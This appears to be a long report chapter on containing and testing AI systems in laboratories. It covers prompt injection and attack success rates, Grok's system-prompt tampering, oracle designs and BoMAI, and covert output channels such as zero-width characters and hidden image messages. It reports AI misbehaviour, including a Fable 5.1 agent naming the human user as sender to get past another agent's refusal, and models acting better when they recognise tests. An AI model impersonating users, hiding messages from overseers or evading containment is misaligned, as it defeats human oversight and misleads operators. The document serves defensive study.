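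A question template removes much more, because the operator fills in a form instead of writing freely. Fixed options also make it possible to calculate how much her choices can disclose. If the form has three menus with eight, four and sixteen options, the limit is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 bits per submission. Two submissions can disclose up to 18 bits, more than enough to single out one of 4,096 people, and their timing may reveal something about her working hours. A free-text box or an attached file removes the limit.

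Templates suit routine tests that many people repeat in the same way, but they work poorly for exploratory tests, in which a tester follows up an odd answer with a question nobody anticipated. She could have a different model rewrite her prompts, but Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting only partly hides who wrote a text. The rewritten prompt also keeps her ideas and any facts she included, and she has now revealed the original to a second system.

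Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models learned from them, and asking researchers to stop publishing would damage their work and careers while protecting them only from future models. A laboratory can at least find out who is most exposed. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a person predicts whether it can recognise that person's writing. Security staff could ask a released model to rate its familiarity with each operator, without revealing the names to the system under test.

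### Memory resets

Resetting the system to a saved state before each session prevents it from combining what it learned in different sessions. Suppose an operator is one of 4,096 people and discloses three new, independent bits of information about herself in each session. A system with memory could identify her after four sessions. A system that is reset never has more than three of those bits at once, which leaves 512 possible people. Resets also make it harder for a system to pursue a plan over weeks, which is why the oracle paper ranks them above restrictions on input.

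Resets work only if they cover every place where information survives. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that retain information about users as profiles, records of events, graphs or lists of numbers. Deleting a chat history may leave a profile that software derived from it. Shared files can also preserve information. In the Gemini simulation, the session began with a short prompt and little history, and the model reconstructed its earlier objections, and its colleagues' reactions to them, from the team's messages. A laboratory therefore has to reset or restrict the workspace as well as the model. Training a new version on old conversations may undo every reset.

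Resetting the system between sessions does not protect information that an operator reveals in full within one session. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Claude Opus identified Piper from that short a text, even though she had logged out, used a private browser window and left out saved memory. An outsider who steals the laboratory's logs can also combine information from separate sessions, even if the system could not.

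A full reset after a short test loses little and makes the results easier to repeat, but an agent that works on a project for weeks would lose its progress. A reasonable compromise is to let it keep notes about the task in a file that people can read, and to delete any notes about the people it works with. Somebody has to check that file, because a note such as "ask again after 6 p.m., when approvals are faster" is about both the task and the people.

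### Filtered files and realistic tests

Filters are good at finding things with a fixed format, such as telephone numbers, but much worse at recognising what a message implies. In Anthropic's first demonstration, the evidence of the affair was an email from a woman who had found Johnson's blue tie under her bed. A filter that searched for the word "affair" or for addresses would have let it through. Lermen and colleagues cite research on medical records and chatbot conversations in which commercial tools removed explicit identifiers but left enough context to infer sensitive facts.

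Giving an agent only the files it needs is safer than giving it everything and trying to remove the dangerous parts. Anthropic recommends comparing the information a model can access with what the people who might interact with it need to know. An agent that fixes software needs the code and the bug reports, but not the team's private messages. An agent that manages email must be able to read it, so the laboratory has to limit what the agent can do with what it reads.

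A record of which files each agent has opened makes later mistakes easier to contain. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) includes such records in its proposal that intelligence agencies treat AI systems as insiders with legitimate access whose trustworthiness they must review repeatedly. A laboratory that kept these records could warn employees if a misbehaving agent had opened files containing their information.

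But the more context a laboratory removes, the less a test resembles ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Real workplaces are full of names, habits and disagreements, so a test set in an office without any would look odd, though the benchmark results do not establish that missing staff details give a test away. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to, a stripped-down test could make a dangerous system look safe.

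Testers can avoid putting real people's secrets at risk by inventing staff, as Anthropic did when it gave a fictional company executives, rivalries and private lives. Invented people also let testers plant a particular piece of personal information and see whether the system uses it. However, a model that has learned about a laboratory's real researchers may realize that a supposedly senior colleague is invented because that person has never published anything. Testers can reduce that risk by inventing people whose jobs rarely leave a public trace, such as payroll clerks and night-shift technicians.

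## Who and what may give the system instructions

The input to an AI system can contain instructions as well as information. Some of those instructions come from people the operator has never met, through a file the operator attaches or a web page the system opens. A laboratory therefore has to decide whose instructions the system should follow and enforce that decision, which is difficult because a language model receives instructions and information in the same form.

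### From the operator to the model

Suppose the tester asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. Before she types anything, software puts a *system prompt* at the start of the session. This contains standing instructions from the developer or the laboratory, which might state the agent's job and the folders it must leave alone. Her request comes next, then the text of an error log she has attached. The software also adds the web pages the agent retrieves when it looks up the error, and the program's output when the agent runs it. A hidden audio command can enter with a spoken request, as can a decoding error if she uses a brain-computer interface.

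The software joins all this into one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, with markers showing where each part came from. Developers train models to give the parts different authority, which is called the *instruction hierarchy*. The system prompt normally outranks the operator's message. Files, web pages and tool results have no authority of their own. If the log contains an instruction to delete a folder, the model should treat it as information about the log rather than as a command.

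OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two ways of breaking this order. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the instructions of the system or its developer. In an indirect attack, instructions in someone else's content divert an agent from what the user asked for. A laboratory has to guard against both, because its operators might attempt a direct attack and can unknowingly give an agent content that contains an indirect one.

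### Why the boundary is soft

A model learns the hierarchy from examples, and nothing in the usual design enforces it. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the system prompt or from a stranger's web page.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares this with ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to send data that the machine would run as code. Engineers responded with measures such as processors that block code from running in memory marked as data. Each measure stopped some attacks, but a full defence required several together.

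Language models have no equivalent mark. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who point out that an attacker can copy any delimiter and claim any priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends delimiters, labels and warnings as good practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

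The *Inseparability* paper offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space without enforcing their separation. The proof doesn't rule out a very low failure rate, and it might not apply to a different design. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better without performing worse, and they resisted injection better on benchmarks. But the software still has to identify which tokens are data. If the tester pastes a stranger's bug report into her own message, software that labels text by sender will treat the report as her words.

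Schneier and Raghavan note that a summary of a conversation can carry an injected instruction forward. The instruction can also come from the model itself. When a long session no longer fits in a model's working memory, agent software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. Willison describes an OpenAI report that some models in training had used these summaries to subvert their own later behaviour.

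Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

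### Poisoned files from careful operators

In a typical prompt injection, an attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions for an agent to forward private messages. When the recipient asks her agent to summarise her inbox, it forwards the messages as if she had requested it. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is at risk.

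Even a careful tester could give the agent text that contains hidden instructions. She might upload a research paper with white lettering on a white background, or paste a program after reading its code but not the long comment at the end. Pasting text may even be riskier than letting the agent fetch it from a web page, because pasted text arrives inside her message, which has more authority than the page.

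### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The firm now reuses attacks that worked across many models as a benchmark, covering harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

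Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. In its comparison, most models from other companies had attack success rates between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies tested with different safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

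These scores depend heavily on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 at release. Anthropic's September card reported 4.8% for the same model on a test with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, although an older model also answered some of the requests in that test.

A fixed list of attacks also can't show what an attacker who studies the target could do. For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack, and allowed it 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test allowed ten attempts, using attacks first developed against an older Claude model. As added safeguards, Anthropic used *probes*, which inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

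| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without added safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios breached despite them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Gray Swan had trained the coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic considers this far easier for attackers than real conditions, where they don't know the exact set-up and risk detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about ordinary customers, but a laboratory with an unreleased model may face a patient attacker with inside knowledge, so the coding results are more relevant to it. The browser result is encouraging, but even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, the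 result would be compatible with breaches in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that a safeguard against hacking misuse had rerouted to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was more vulnerable to prompt injection. The safeguard rerouted about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The misuse safeguard had weakened the system's protection against prompt injection, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

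Training has brought much of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built because people could not find weaknesses fast enough. OpenAI trains its models against such attacks, and in its own tests the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so the Gray Swan benchmark is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

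### Grok's system prompt

An insider who can edit the system prompt doesn't need prompt injection, because the model already gives that text high priority. In 2025, xAI twice attributed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, to an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

In February, someone added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered it when Grok displayed its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes this episode while reporting on a second one.

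At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Users then noticed the bot bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the person bypassed the existing code review for prompt changes and that xAI did not name them.

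The company then adopted three measures:

- It published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public can comment on changes.
- It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It announced a round-the-clock team to deal with problems that automated systems miss.

xAI already had a review process in May, so the lesson is mainly about enforcement. If the live system loads only prompts that the review software has approved and digitally signed, an employee can't skip the review by editing the running copy. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use, and for an unreleased model it could reveal safeguards or confidential plans. Users caught both changes because Grok's behaviour was public and odd. A subtle change to a model that twenty people are testing could go unnoticed for much longer, so a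 laboratory needs its own automatic check that the live prompt matches the approved one.

### Models without refusal training

Some testers use a *helpful-only* version of a model, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to run a multi-week campaign on simulated social media, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions in a country. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

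The scores show how much the refusals were preventing, but not whether the campaign would have influenced real people, because its targets were simulated users. If someone steals a tester's login to the public version and asks for such a campaign, the model will probably refuse, but with the helpful-only version the thief may need only the login. Acharya and Delaney warn in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that models in internal use before release already attract theft, misuse and sabotage, and a version that refuses nothing is an even more attractive target.

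Refusal training is only one layer of protection. OpenAI combines it with classifiers and later detection of misuse, and applies stricter settings to accounts it considers risky. A company can also put different safeguards around the same model for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply and pass verification to get Mythos. Even without additional safeguards, the previous Mythos refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests in one test. A helpful-only model has also lost this tendency to refuse, so its access rules should be stricter than those for Mythos.

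A laboratory can give named people access for one test and a fixed period, and keep the model away from the internet and real accounts. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, draws on member companies' practices and recommends clearly scoped use policies for outside testers. Limiting access also reduces independent scrutiny, because fewer people can check what the model can do.

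Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep the blocking classifiers on when they test its models. As a result, older models answered 23% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan benchmark. Such a test measures the product customers use, but testers learn less about the new model.

### Controls on accounts and configuration

A model can't verify a claim of authority that arrives as text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In a rare case during internal use, a Fable 5.1 agent sent a second agent a request for a code review, and the second agent refused because a message from another agent was not the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message that named the human user as its sender.

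An authenticated login keeps out impostors if the laboratory's software attaches the operator's identity to each instruction and no model can write to that field. The Frontier Model Forum recommends login methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys, and advises against permanent credentials. Authentication does not protect against a genuine operator who pastes in a poisoned file or gives an unsafe instruction because the system persuaded her to. It also takes time, and an operator who loses her key may be unable to work for a morning.

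Asking questions and configuring the system should require separate privileges. A tester who can only ask questions can't switch off a filter or give the agent a new tool, even if the system convinces her that she should, and neither can an intruder who takes over her account. An ordinary message may still get around the configuration if the model wrongly lets it override the system prompt. Testers who study how prompts affect behaviour will find the separation frustrating, but they can have a copy of the system to configure themselves, provided that it has no access to real data or equipment.

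Review and logging of prompt changes should also cover tool descriptions, filter settings and the memory files an agent reads at the start of a session, since any of them can carry instructions. Review can stop one employee from acting alone, especially under a two-person rule, but it won't stop a harmful change that the reviewer fails to understand or agrees with. A log can't prevent harmful changes, but if it keeps the exact text and time of each change, investigators can work out which test results a bad prompt affected. Waiting for a reviewer can delay the fix when a prompt is causing harm, especially at night, so a laboratory could let the person on duty restore the last approved version without review but still require review for a new one.

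### Controls on files and devices

An *allowlist* specifies the file types and sources the system may read and blocks everything else. Plain text is the safest common type, because documents and spreadsheets can contain comments, hidden layers and small programs. Converting a document to plain text before upload lets the operator see words that the original layout hid. The operator might still overlook a malicious sentence in a 300-page manual, and a trusted source can pass on an attack if someone has tampered with it.

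The restriction also interferes with some tests, since testers have to give a model spreadsheets to learn how it handles them. Testers can open unusual files in a separate session that has no private data and no tools that affect anything outside it. They have to treat the model's answers as untrusted too, because a summary can repeat an instruction injected through the file.

A ban on personal devices and removable media keeps people from bypassing the allowlist. A memory stick can bring in an unchecked file and take out a copy of the session log. A personal laptop may have malicious software or copy the tester's work to a private account. A company-managed machine can have malicious software as well, and the ban doesn't stop someone from retyping a few lines from memory. The ban hinders outside testers the most because they often rely on their own tools. The laboratory should offer a way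 to inspect and install those tools before the test starts. Assistive and medical devices need individual exceptions.

### Confirming consequential commands

If a system asks its operator for approval before a consequential action, the operator can catch an injected instruction that every earlier check missed. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to stop for the user's approval, for example before certain purchases or messages. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

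This kind of confirmation depends on the model requesting it, and a successful injection could prevent the request. It is safer to use a second channel, in which software outside the model holds the action until the operator approves it on another device. That device shows the exact command and its destination instead of the model's description of them. An attacker would then also need to control the second device or fool the operator.

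Fooling her may be the easier of the two. The command may look harmless, or the system may have spent an hour persuading her that it is. She will also read less carefully if the device interrupts her fifty times a day. As with commands from a brain-computer interface, the laboratory should use the second channel only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending files outside the organisation, spending money or changing the system's own permissions.

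## Limiting what the system can say and show

An operator may approve a harmful action because the system has persuaded her that it is safe, so some researchers would limit the system's answers. The strictest limits come from work on oracles and assume a superintelligent system that would use any answer it could to escape. No laboratory could do much of its ordinary work under these limits, but some parts would be easy to adopt and useful today.

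### Yes, no or undetermined

The narrowest proposal lets the system answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". For example, a tester looking for security flaws could ask whether a program lets strangers read its password file. Without "undetermined", the system would have to guess when it couldn't determine the answer, and the tester couldn't tell a guess from a finding. But the system could also use "undetermined" to withhold what it knows, so the tester should include some questions whose answers she already knows.

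Software has to enforce the limit by accepting three codes and discarding everything else. It should also release every answer after the same delay. If an observer could distinguish four delays, each delay would carry two bits, which is more than the answer itself.

A less severe rule allows longer answers if the question is narrow and people can check the result. The tester could ask for an input that crashes the program, then try it on a computer she can wipe afterwards, which is much quicker than searching for one herself. The best questions have only one correct answer, because the system then can't hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,000 inputs crash the program, its choice among them can carry almost 10 bits of hidden information. She could narrow the choice by asking for the shortest such input, but checking that no shorter one exists is harder.

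*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) extends the idea of comparing several oracles' answers to cover work that people can't check at all. Superintelligent systems, each isolated from the others, would evaluate one another's claims, and people would trust the group that consistently agreed. The systems would need to be truly different, because systems that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake without communicating.

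In their paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would also ban long undirected conversations. Each reply from the operator shows the system which of its arguments are working, and if a conversation has no purpose, nobody can tell when it has strayed. A laboratory can apply the rule by having the operator write down a question and a stopping point before each session and start a new session for anything else. Some testers need an exemption, since a model may behave badly only after a hundred turns.

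### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions as well, to *safe questions* that people could answer without the system's help, given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and they seem equally likely to work. She asks the system which to try first. Its answer is one bit, and experts can review the question beforehand. Yampolskiy argues that the system can only speed up her work, because she might have picked the same cure by luck.

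The weakness of this argument is that a system's choices, unlike lucky guesses, may not be random. Twenty choices between two options can be made in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. If one of those sequences led to disaster, a scientist tossing a coin would hit it about once in a million attempts, but a system able to identify that sequence could choose it every time. Every answer would look harmless, and the experts would have approved every question. They would need to consider what a series of answers could add up to, which is much harder than reviewing one question.

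Important questions that meet the conditions are also rare, and people will want to relax the conditions once the answers prove useful.

Babcock and colleagues describe a version in which software securely shuffles the answers to a few yes-or-no questions before releasing them. If the system could choose the order in which it answered ten questions, the order could carry up to log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits, more than twice the 10 bits that the answers could carry. Shuffling removes any message hidden in the order, but the answers may still be false.

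### What a limit on bits achieves

An answer chosen from three options carries at most log₂3, or about 1.585 bits, so 100 such answers carry at most about 158 bits. A 500-word reply has roughly 3,000 characters, including spaces. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character because much of it is predictable, so the reply carries roughly 3,000 bits, about 19 times as much as the 100 answers.

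The figure of 158 is a maximum, while 3,000 is an estimate for natural prose. A system that freely chose each character from the 95 printable ones on a standard English keyboard could fit almost 20,000 bits into the same space.

Low limits on output slow manipulation. Models persuade mainly by supplying many claims, and a system that can only choose among three replies can't make claims, flatter the operator, or explain why a rule is foolish. An operator who asks 20 questions a day would receive at most about 158 bits in a working week. At one bit per character, that is about 26 words of English, and she would still have to decode them.

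But a harmful answer can be as short as the one-bit diagnosis in Schroeder de Witt's analysis. If a tester asks whether a component is safe to install, a single false "yes" could lead them to install an unsafe one.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may choose only from a list of answers that people have examined and believe cannot lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that caution might make this list much smaller than users would like. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but nobody knows how to make that estimate for a superintelligent system.

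The list can fail if people combine answers. Suppose they are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. This can also happen with one oracle if its reward depends on events after the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that people verify each part and settle its reward before asking for the next.

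An answer chosen from a list can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. For advice that has no obvious test, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding the recommended project and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

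### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

The other design in their paper does not limit the length of an answer and is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate the reader.

Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an *erasure*. If no erasure occurs, the laboratory shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. If an erasure occurs, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only for answers that people never read and so can't be influenced by.

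The reward is *R* = *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the quantity people want to know, such as a share price in three months, and *o* is the oracle's prediction. *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a graph of causes and effects in which the state of the actual world has no influence on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world.

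Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure if people did. A company that would have earned 6 with no public prediction earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on public ones.

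That error results from removing the incentive. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfect, and it would have caused most of the profit it predicted. A public forecast that a bank will fail could likewise help cause the failure. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic, but it doesn't test safety, because the network only guessed profits and could not have manipulated anyone.

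The design suits warnings especially well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have a reason not to make predictions like these.

The conditions are demanding:

- The automatic judge must itself resist manipulation.
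- Somebody must measure the true answer after an erasure. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors will then really test it.
- Nobody may put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

The oracle also learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people don't have to throw real answers away.

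Both versions assume a system that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. A current language model has already learned how to persuade, both from human text and from several rounds of training, and a new reward rule would not necessarily remove that ability.

### The sealed operator room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the system can write freely, but its computer and the operator are shut in a room together. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. In one version, the operator is inside a glass box surrounded by vacuums and concrete, and types by blocking laser beams.

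The system, called BoMAI, displays text on a screen. The operator types a response and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange repeats. BoMAI chooses its text only to maximise its reward in the current session, or *episode*, which has a time limit. When the operator presses the button to leave the room, software ends the episode before the door opens and enters a reward of zero for every remaining exchange. Events outside the room can then no longer change the episode's rewards, so BoMAI cannot increase its reward by acquiring power there.

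The walls contain information only until the operator leaves, because she remembers what she read. After that, safety depends on BoMAI having had no incentive to give her a harmful idea.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a system could believe it had a reason to affect the world outside the room. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and so trick the operator into starting something after she leaves that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the correct one. They address this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They multiply a theory's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it needs. A theory that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory and so get less weight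 than the correct one.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories for good approaches 1. The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate but dangerous theories need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It doesn't cover the early episodes, for which they argue informally that, long before BoMAI knew enough to plan anything outside, it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards. No one can build BoMAI as described, because it has to compare an enormous number of possible worlds.

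Even a system with no goals outside the room could mislead the operator, because it earns its reward by convincing her. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if an answer turns out to be wrong, a team of operators could hear a new proposal in one episode and ask for the best argument against it in the next. They consider blackmail more serious. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, but it can affect the outside world only through the operator, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing once she left. Inaction is a good response to a threat, but it does not help when she believes a bad answer, because the system would be useless to a laboratory that never acted on its answers.

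### A thousand uses at 1 in 10,000

All these limits might fail, so Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes using the most capable systems as seldom as possible. Suppose people use an oracle 1,000 times and each use has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Turchin concludes that rare use makes imperfect safeguards worth having. A 10% chance of disaster is still far too high, but with 100 uses it would be about 1%.

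The calculation treats the uses as independent, but a single flaw could affect all of them. Even so, the chance of no disaster is at least 90%, because the chance of at least one cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. The chance of no disaster could be as high as 99.99% if one flaw would make every use fail together.

The assumption that the risk stays constant matters much more. If the risk doubled after every 250 uses, the chance of no disaster would fall to about 69%. The risk could rise if operators grow careless, the system learns about them, or the developer improves it. Turchin expects risk to rise steeply with capability. On a rough scale borrowed from human IQ, an oracle at 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, while one at 1,000 would be too dangerous to run once.

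Testers would need far too many trials to confirm the figure of 1 in 10,000, as they would for rare breaches by operators. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, they would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster, 30 times as many as the plan allows.

A quota on how often people use an oracle AI doesn't limit how much each use produces, so it needs a separate limit on the output of a single use. Turchin suggests asking the oracle for the code of a simpler program that searches for life-extending drugs, so that people need to run the oracle only once. But that program can then run a million times, and it could contain anything the oracle put there.

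### What an answer can do to the reader's computer

A system's output can leak information without persuading anyone if it can act on the machine that displays it. Many chat programs turn formatting marks in a model's text into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture stored on another website, the program has to request it, and the address it requests can contain words from the conversation. Confidential text can therefore leave the laboratory without the operator clicking anything. The operator has to click a link, but the link can display the name of one site and lead to another.

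Text can also contain *control characters*, which tell software how to handle the text. In a command-line window, some sequences can erase or overwrite a line, so the operator sees something different from what the program produced. Other characters change the reading direction and can make code appear in a different order from the one the computer follows. Some characters have no width. A system that could add or omit one after each word could hide 500 bits in a 500-word answer, about three times the most that 100 three-way answers can carry.

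Plain-text display removes most of these risks. The software loads no pictures, shows web addresses as ordinary text, and displays only characters on an approved list, removing any others or replacing them with a visible label. The laboratory should keep the original output in a protected log, because unexplained hidden characters are evidence about the system. The approved list has to depend on the language because Persian, for example, uses a zero-width character in normal spelling. Testers lose tables, diagrams and properly formatted equations, so the laboratory may want a second, isolated screen for those.

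Restricting a system's output to plain text doesn't remove messages hidden in its choice of words. A system can send one bit of information each time it chooses between "big" and "large", even though every word is visible.

Copying is also dangerous because a copied command may include characters the operator can't see, and a line break at the end can make it run as soon as she pastes it. The computer that displays the answers should therefore not share a clipboard with *privileged tools*, meaning those that can change permissions, equipment or other people's files. The operator can retype short commands, but for longer code she can use software that shows its exact contents, then test the code on a disposable machine before running it elsewhere. Retyping removes hidden characters, but it would not have helped the tester who trusted a reasonable-looking command and installed a bad component.

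Output also reaches people who never meant to read it. Babcock and colleagues suggest that intrusion alarms may need to censor the details of what happened. An alarm that quotes the system would show its words to a technician who isn't trained to handle them. They also mention that a system could put messages in graphs of the computer's power use by adjusting its calculations.

### Images that shift human judgement

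Pictures hold far more information than text, and the viewer can't inspect it all. Babcock and colleagues warn that a system could hide messages in the images it produces, and suggest adding noise to outputs to destroy the messages. An image might also influence a viewer through details she doesn't notice.

Image-recognition software may correctly identify an elephant, then confidently call it a clock after a small change to the picture that a person would dismiss as a flaw. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that such changes affect people too. When participants had to choose between pictures, the changes shifted their choices in the intended direction somewhat more often than chance, but did not make them see elephants as clocks.

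The earlier experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found even less agreement between people and the software about altered images. The agreement was weak and varied a great deal between participants and between images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people matched a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few labels on offer. When the researchers controlled for this and other details of the design, agreement fell to nearly chance. The two sets of results are compatible because people rarely see the images the way the software classifies them, but a forced choice can reveal a preference too slight for them to notice.

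An effect this small could not make an operator release a system or approve a command she understood, but it could matter for close decisions that people make quickly and in large numbers. In a hypothetical case, if an altered chart raised the share of people choosing one of two equally good options from 50% to 55%, it would change about 50 decisions in 1,000. No experiment has tested altered charts on people who supervise AI.

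The remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway. For charts, the system can supply the numbers, and fixed software can draw them in a standard style. The operator can then check the numbers, and the system has no control over individual pixels. Blurring or compressing a photograph may remove some hidden detail, but it may also remove detail the operator needs, for example in a medical scan.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

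Babcock and colleagues define *heavy* containment as measures people could trust even against a superintelligent system. *Medium* containment raises costs modestly, keeping them within the same order of magnitude, and *light* containment has to be simple and convenient. Their examples mostly concern the machine. The table places output limits beside examples with similar costs.

| Level | Examples from Babcock and colleagues | Output limits of similar cost | Work that remains practical |
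|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Plain-text display, visible hidden characters, no automatic loading of pictures | Nearly all |
| Medium | Real-time outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware | Narrow questions, planned conversations, inspection of code before it leaves | Most tests, more slowly |
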